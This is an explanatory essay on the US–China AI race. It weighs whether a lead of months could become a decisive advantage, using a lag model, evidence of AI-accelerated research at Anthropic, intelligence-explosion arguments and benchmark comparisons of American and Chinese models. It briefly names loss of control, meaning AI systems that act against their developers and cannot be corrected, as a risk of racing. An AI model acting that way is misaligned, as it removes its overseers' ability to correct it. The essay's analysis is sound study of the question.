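# The US–China AI race and the question of decisive advantage

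## What is the argument that the United States must win the AI race?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and since about 2017 American politicians, officials and technology executives have called their rivalry a race. Often the word means only competition over markets, jobs and military equipment. In its strongest sense, it implies that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain power over every other country and keep it, and the loser could never catch up.

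The best-known statement of this strong version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win." Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took a similar position in its annual report. The chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", modelled on the crash programme that built the first atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the commission's top recommendation. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for AI equipment, which would give that equipment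 priority over other orders in the defence supply chain.

The Trump administration took up the language in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". On 13 September 2026 reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed the day before. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

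The claim has affected policy. Earlier in 2026 Trump called off an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a scaled-back version two weeks later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the signed version set up voluntary government testing of powerful new models thirty days before release, down from ninety in the earlier draft.

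### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. For example, a single system could do the jobs of both a tax accountant and a programmer. Definitions vary, and the commission uses an unusually demanding one, under which AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is close to what most writers call superintelligence.

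Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that could finish in weeks the weapons research that would take a national laboratory decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Arguments about the race mostly concern superintelligence, even when people say AGI, because they expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

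A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including by disarming them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The usual example is the American atomic monopoly after 1945, but even that one is doubtful. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, one participant thought the United States could have used its first bombs to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived losing a few cities. Russia can destroy the United States today but cannot dominate it, and the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that domination may be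 a much higher bar than destruction.

Compounding means that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, so progress accelerates. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The generations then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within two years. Nobody expects this pattern to continue forever, but it shows why people who believe in compounding care about small leads.

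Growth levels off when it slows towards a ceiling, either permanently or for a long time. Airliners, for example, became much faster until the 1960s and have cruised at about the same speed since.

### How the idea reached Washington

At first, only a small circle of researchers who tried to forecast advanced AI and its dangers used Bostrom's term. Talk of a race with China began separately. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history by the AI policy publication Transformer, traces it to 2017, when China's State Council announced a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

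Companies soon used the alarm about China to seek public money and argue against regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding; one official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned him about a data scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned that limits on work such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, pressed for larger Pentagon budgets and won large contracts.

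The two lines of thought came together under President Biden. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Some of the people behind the controls came from the forecasting world. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became popular in policy circles to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded two of the think tanks that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy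 is also its own main funder.

Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the rise of the domination version of the argument to 2024, with Aschenbrenner's essay and one by Amodei. Before that, most talk of an AI race could equally have meant economic competition. Trump's officials have since moved partly back towards that economic meaning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, another adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on "the American technology stack". Lobbyists cite the race to oppose almost any rule. A website that received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI", and OpenAI has cited competition with China as a reason to relax copyright law.

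All this is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not prove the argument wrong. The companies' interests also differ. Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposes the export controls that Anthropic supports.

### The security case

Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, and their case does not depend on who profits from it. Part of that case is conventional and does not require superintelligence. The commission found that China is developing AI for unmanned systems, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to shape how an enemy thinks), and that Chinese leaders pursue new technology partly to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. It warned that China's progress may erode deterrence in the Pacific. Leaders of both parties share the worry. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said that "if America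 falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told interviewers in September 2026 that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

Aschenbrenner goes much further. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years in AI would open a gap of the same size. He thinks even a lead of months could plausibly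 be decisive, because that might be all that separates roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He also claims that the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, which the Gulf War can't illustrate because Iraq had none.

In this account, China is behind the United States but could still catch up. It could build power plants and data centres faster, and it could steal algorithms or trained models from American companies with weak security.

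Aschenbrenner considers defeat intolerable because of the kind of state that might win. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines that always obey. That would remove the threat of the coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he points to its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. He does not want the survival of free government to depend on the party's restraint. Defence planners often reason this way, because a government can change its intentions faster than its rivals can rebuild their armed forces. The reasoning is stronger still if the loser could never recover.

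Aschenbrenner also argues for a large lead on safety grounds, because it would give the United States time to slow down. With a two-year lead, the country could pause for six months at a dangerous moment to make sure it could control its AI systems, whereas with a two-month lead a pause would be too risky. He considers an early treaty hopeless because either side would gain too much by breaking it in secret, and he would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear.

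### The premises

Speeches about the race leave most of the reasoning out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct it from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who that owner is, and somebody else is racing too. Mateusz adds a further step, that racing remains the best bet after other countries have reacted to it. With the timing spelled out as well, the argument has six premises:

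1. Capability will compound. AI will take over more and more of the work of improving AI, and progress will accelerate instead of levelling off.
2. The leader will stay ahead long enough. A lead of months or a few years will last until its holder can use it, in spite of copying, theft and the follower's own progress.
3. Capability will turn into decisive power. Better AI will yield weapons, industry and intelligence strong enough to dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons.
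4. China is trying to get there first, or will try once it sees what is at stake.
5. Racing raises the chance of winning. The United States gains more by speeding up than it loses by provoking China to do the same.
6. The gain exceeds the added risk. Escaping Chinese domination, or securing American predominance, is worth the extra danger of sabotage, war and loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' wishes and that nobody can correct.

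The sections that follow test these premises in turn.

The first four premises describe the world, and all of them have to hold. Someone who gave the first an 80 per cent chance, and each of the next three 80 per cent if the ones before it were true, would be about 41 per cent confident in all four. A proponent can fairly reply that a 41 per cent chance of facing permanent domination is enough to justify acting. The argument then depends mostly on the fifth and sixth premises, which compare racing with the alternatives and which politicians seldom argue for. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, simply asserted a version of the sixth when he ordered AI into a range of military systems: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the fit between what AI systems do and what people want from them.) Proponents have also offered little support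 for the fourth. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

The second premise is also somewhat in tension with the reasons people give for urgency. Aschenbrenner thinks China could erase the American lead by theft, and that the key algorithmic ideas could be explained in an hour-long phone call. But the argument requires a lead to become very hard to erase once AI is powerful enough. His answer is to lock down the laboratories before that point and then let the American lead compound. The case for racing therefore depends on good security at least as much as on speed.

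### Arguments that need less

Much of the everyday case for competing with China does not depend on these premises. The Action Plan promises American workers high-paying jobs building data centres and power supplies. It also calls for allies to build on American chips and models, and says the country with the largest AI industry will set technical standards. Cyber defence is another good reason to stay near the front, since a bank or an electricity company needs defensive tools about as good as the ones its attackers use. None of these benefits requires dominance, and talk of dominance can make them harder to achieve. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, commenting on the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), saw a tension between announcing "dominance" and asking allies to depend on American technology.

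Without a decisive advantage to be won, the race has no finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody speaks of a "GDP race", and that a country that falls behind in ordinary competition may catch up in time. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, think an American lead is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other competitive industry, so it should be weighed against its drawbacks. A bigger share of the world's cloud business is worth a lot of money, but it does not justify a serious risk of nuclear war.

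The two kinds of argument can recommend opposite policies on selling advanced chips to China. If the first country to reach AGI gains lasting dominance, selling the chips helps China get there. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, selling them is how the United States wins, as Nvidia and Sacks have both argued.

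## When does a lead of a few months grow, and when does it fade?

The race argument holds only if AI capability compounds and the leader stays ahead long enough to use its lead. Both conditions depend on how much AI improves in the months that separate the two countries. A seven-month lead could mean slightly better software, or it could mean systems that the rival cannot begin to match.

### A model of a fixed lag

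Let A(t) be the leader's capability in month t. The follower travels the same path L months later, so its capability is A(t − L). The lag L is seven months in every example unless stated otherwise. The model is only an illustration, and seven months is not an estimate of the American lead, which the next section covers. Seven months is similar to one measured gap, though, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

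In this model, the leader's lead equals the progress it has made in the past seven months. The lead grows if the leader made more progress in those months than in the seven before them, and shrinks if it made less.

| How capability grows | Leader's advantage | Result with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 14 points a year | a gap of 14 × L/12 points | about 8 points, permanently |
| Exponential, doubling every d months | a ratio of 2^(L/d) | 2 if d is seven months, 128 if d is one month |
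| Hyperbolic, heading for infinity at date T | a ratio of 1 + L/(T − t) | 2 with seven months to go, 8 with one month to go |
| Approach to a ceiling 40 points away, time constant 24 months | a gap of 40 × e^(−t/24) × (e^(L/24) − 1) points | 13.5 points at first, 5 after two years, 1.8 after four |

The linear case assumes the rate of progress measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from scores on many tests. A lead of eight points is a real but ordinary advantage, roughly the gap between GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which followed seven months later.

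If capability grows exponentially, a country with a seven-month lead stays ahead by a constant factor that depends only on the doubling time. The leader is always twice as capable if capability doubles every seven months, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every month, because the lead then spans seven doublings.

Hyperbolic growth is faster still. Capability at time t is proportional to 1/(T − t), so it climbs towards infinity as the date T approaches, and a seven-month lead gives a larger advantage every week. Toby Ord of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that people who use such curves expect them to fit for a while and then break down before reaching infinity.

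In the last case, the leader starts 40 points below the ceiling, and every 24 months the remaining distance shrinks to about 37 per cent of what it was. The gap between leader and follower starts out larger than in the linear case, because the leader at first improves by about 20 points a year. The follower never overtakes, but the gap shrinks as both approach the ceiling.

Whether growth is linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds grow exponentially. A constant gap in index points may therefore be a constant ratio in another quantity, and a straight line on an index does not rule out exponential growth. Taking a logarithm does not make hyperbolic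 growth linear, because if a quantity reaches infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

A short lead can become large even without explosive progress. Ord considers self-improvement that speeds up progress tenfold without changing the shape of the curve. A seven-month lag would then equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. If progress were linear, the gap would grow from 8 points to 82 during the seven months before the follower got the same speed-up, and then stop growing.

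### Where the model can go wrong

The numbers assume that the lag stays fixed, that the follower steals nothing, and that no bottleneck holds up both sides at once.

The lag could lengthen if self-improvement depends on something the follower lacks, such as chips. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies, even if its systems are equally good. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A follower with that share might improve more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, so a seven-month lag would grow.

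The lag could also shorten, because the follower can hear what works instead of having to discover it. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

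Theft matters most when growth is fastest. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Suppose a spy copies the leader's newest model and the follower needs one month to get it running, which cuts the lag from seven months to one. In the linear case, the gap drops from 8 points to about 1. If capability doubles every month, the leader goes from 128 times the follower's capability to twice. To keep the lag at one month, though, the follower would have to improve the stolen model with its own chips and staff, or steal again.

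A shared bottleneck also helps the follower. If both sides have to wait for the same thing, such as a new generation of chips, the leader has to stop first, and the follower catches up while the leader waits. A wait of seven months or more erases a seven-month lead if it ends for both sides at the same time.

### High ceilings and short windows

A ceiling on AI capability would rule out a decisive advantage only if progress levelled off before AI became dangerous, although people who expect a ceiling often conclude that nobody can gain such an advantage. Suppose capability doubles every month at first, then slows towards a ceiling 1,000 times above today's level, and the leader is seven months ahead. After ten months the leader is at 500 times today's level and the follower is at about 8 times. That gap could be decisive even though growth is about to stop. Seven months later the follower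 has reached 500 and the leader 992, so for most software buyers they are almost level again.

The example is also a problem for people who expect AI to compound. The leader's advantage falls from 64-fold at the halfway mark to about 8-fold four months later. In all four cases, the follower reaches each level of capability exactly seven months after the leader, so a widening gap is useful only if the leader can act on it before the follower reaches the same level.

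How long the leader has to use its advantage depends on what the follower needs to be safe. If a fixed level of ability is enough to secure the follower's computer networks and keep its missile submarines hidden, the leader has seven months, however fast AI improves. If the follower has to keep pace with the leader's newest attacks, the leader keeps its advantage for as long as fast progress continues. Turning software into military power also takes time, and a later section covers whether months would be enough.

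### Which curve is AI on?

Epoch AI's index is the most useful public record. As of September 2026, Epoch AI had fitted a line to the scores of 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Each had set a new record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, while the record-setting models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year.

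That change of pace could reflect a better technique that arrived once, or progress that compounds. Two straight lines, the second steeper, would suggest the first, whereas compounding should produce a curve that keeps bending upwards. In an April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to several measures of capability. Across three of the measures together, two straight lines fitted best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. But on any one measure, several upward-bending curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not tell from the data which explanation was right. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

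Results since then slightly favour acceleration. If the trend for reasoning models had continued, the best model in mid-November would have scored about 168, with a 90 per cent range from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues, which is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. But it is a single model, and it followed a flat period. None of the models from mid-June to mid-August that Epoch AI had scored by September beat Claude Fable 5.

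The flat patch appears to conflict with Amodei's account of the same months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. However, he can see models that his company has not released, and outsiders can't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this explains the discrepancy. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Someone who looks only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same, but Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

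METR's study, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is the best evidence from inside a laboratory. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the lag model, if progress sped up from 14 to 28 points a year, a seven-month gap would grow from 8 points to 16.

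The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up in late 2025. But METR was not looking for this result. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

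The evidence from Google DeepMind is weaker. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But the company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored 166 on the Epoch index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart, about a point below the line for reasoning models.

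Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind, or may have been using the term loosely. But the remark is also compatible with a score close to the old trend. If each improvement takes more work to find than the last, a laboratory needs ever more research effort just to keep its old pace. AI can be a major source of that effort, so a steady trend may already include a lot of self-improvement.

AI progress has probably sped up at one leading company, probably in large part because of AI. But for progress to compound, the pace has to keep rising beyond a doubling, and people have argued for decades about whether it could.

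### The case for an intelligence explosion

In a classic 1965 argument, the mathematician I. J. Good said that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones, in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

Ord sets out a more precise version from economists. Let the speed of progress be k × A^r, where A is capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, it grows hyperbolically, and if r is between 0 and 1, it grows more slowly than an exponential. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software. Doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, which should speed up the search for further gains. Two effects work against this. Researchers working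 at the same time get in one another's way, so twice as many produce only 2^λ times as much, where λ is at most 1. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, an effect whose strength is β. The result is r = 1 + λ − β, so software efficiency grows hyperbolically if λ is larger than β, that is, if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

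The formula already includes diminishing returns, which are a common objection to the possibility of an explosion. They prevent one only if they are strong enough.

METR's findings suggest that the benefit of AI labour is large, and Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates its size. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.) Overall capability depends on software and computing power, and AI had mainly sped up software progress. For overall progress to go twice as fast, software progress had to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on researchers and on experiments, which use chips. If researchers and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of research labour, so labour had to rise by a factor of about four to nine. After allowing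 for the easy ideas already used up, Cotra estimates a factor of roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) treats this kind of speedup separately from an explosion of intelligence itself. But faster research may lead to smarter systems, which Cotra argues would speed researchers up still more. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

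According to Mowshowitz, METR also reported no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part a sceptic would most want to read.

### The case against

Cotra's arithmetic can also support the other side. Ten times as much research labour only doubled the pace of progress. If the square-root rule holds, 100 times as much labour would make software progress only ten times as fast, and harder problems would slow it further.

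The square root comes from the need for experiments. AI can quickly multiply the researchers at a laboratory, but not the chips on which they test their ideas. New chip capacity is doubling every nine months by the count of Bogaart and colleagues, but that pace depends on chip factories and power stations. The limit could be tighter than a square root. If experiments take up half the time of a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. Proponents can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, and that more efficient software lets each one use less computing power. The biggest disagreement about a software-driven explosion is probably over how far these savings can go.

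In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Ideas become harder to find, a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential step, and physical limits eventually constrain growth. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, list the paper among what may be the strongest arguments against one. The hypothesis requires growth to last until machines are many times more intelligent than people, and one year of doubled progress at Anthropic is far short of that. The objection is weaker against the race argument, which needs growth to last only until the leader can dominate its rivals.

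Another doubt is whether AI can do the parts of research that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. The models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on those that required judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and takes a long time to show. If people have to keep making those choices,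 they will limit the pace of AI research.

The recent speed of improvement may also be temporary. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, found that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can raise spending on one method much faster than its total budget only while that method is a small part of the total. Even endless growth on this measure would not prove much about intelligence in general. Ord points out that a system could complete tasks of any length with perfect reliability and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

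### How fast can the loop turn?

Ord's own contribution is to account for the time each round of self-improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The economists' equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back into research at once. In practice, a person or an AI has to design a better system, train it and put it to work in each round. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a given date only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit in before it, because a finite number of finite improvements never adds up to infinity.

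He thinks this very unlikely. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of the whole and would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. If rounds of improvement can't get shorter than some minimum, and each one raises capability by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. The hyperbolic growth in the table is then at most temporary.

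A lead widens whenever growth is faster than exponential, even if capability never reaches infinity. Ord describes a system whose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability stays finite, but a leader seven months ahead is about 10 times as capable as the follower after seven months and about 86 times as capable after a year. Ord says that self-improvement could be dangerously fast without an explosion, and that it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

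Even a required minimum wait between models might not slow AI progress much. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the effect for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He estimated that applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty.

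No simple measurement could settle the matter early. Ord shows that the returns to self-improvement over any limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because later returns can make up for a slow start or undo a fast one. Returns that rise with capability are only weak evidence for an explosion. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the self-improvement loop is getting shorter.

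Where growth would stop is just as uncertain. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, training data and intelligence itself, and these could lie at very different heights. Some apply only to a particular method, so a leader could get stuck at the limits of its approach while a follower with a better one overtook it.

Ord finds it plausible that growth in AI capability would start as an exponential at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI takes over the work. It would then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds of improvement are as short as they can get, and flatten as it nears a ceiling. While capability doubles once a year, a leader seven months ahead is only 1.5 times as capable as the follower. If the doubling time falls to a month, the ratio climbs to 128, stays there until the leader comes close to the ceiling,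 and then starts to fall back towards 1.

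## How far ahead is the United States, and is China running the same race?

On most public measures, the best American AI models were four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones in 2026. No Chinese model has topped Epoch AI's index of general capability since 2023. Estimates of the lead range from a few weeks to most of a year, and in July some analysts concluded from one Chinese model, Kimi K3, that the lead was gone.

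Several groups have tried to measure the gap between US and Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered one from a rival Chinese company in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures only hacking ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimated the gap for Kimi K3 soon after its announcement. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared user ratings as of March.

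| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models on a general index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models on the same index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Stanford, March 2026 | User ratings of the best American and Chinese models | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | about 8 months |
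| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on an index of everyday usefulness | about 1.5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Stanford's 2.7 per cent gap looks tiny because it is a percentage of a rating on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The leading models stood at about 1,500 in March, so the gap is about 40 points, which means people prefer the stronger model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would change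 nothing about the models, but the same gap would become 8 per cent.

Epoch AI's four-month figure is for open-weight models, but the best of those in early 2026 were Chinese, so it roughly applies to China. It is hard to reconcile with the eight-point gap reported alongside it. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, eight points take about seven months. Epoch AI's own example of a gap that size is the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. The mismatch may be partly because new models arrive in jumps, so a follower can be a few months behind the previous record but many points behind the current one.

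The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as good as two American models then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on public mathematics tests, within a few points of OpenAI's new GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. When CAISI combined all the results, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

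When every strong model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can't show which is better, and companies can train their models towards a public test, deliberately or not. Companies also have good reasons to publish flattering results. CAISI notes that Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, went public in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July. CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the two rivals, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and its estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven.

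### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. The next day brought Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had toppled the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

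There was real evidence for this view. Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's ranking for front-end coding, where models build web pages and people vote on the results. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With that gap, voters would prefer Kimi K3's page about 57 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model also came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work, in which models produce spreadsheets and other documents from thousands of input files. Moonshot charges less for Kimi K3 than Anthropic does for Claude Opus 4.8, but Kimi K3 cost more to run on the office test and took nearly an hour per task.

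Kimi K3 was far behind on harder technical work. It solved about 39 per cent of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, where some American models scored close to 90 per cent. The gap in hacking ability was about as wide. In a joint test called ExploitBench, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (both figures from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It never reached the last step, running the attacker's own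 code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws.

The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network that, unlike most real ones, had no defenders. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts and the strongest American models finished six or seven times, so the difference is partly one of reliability.

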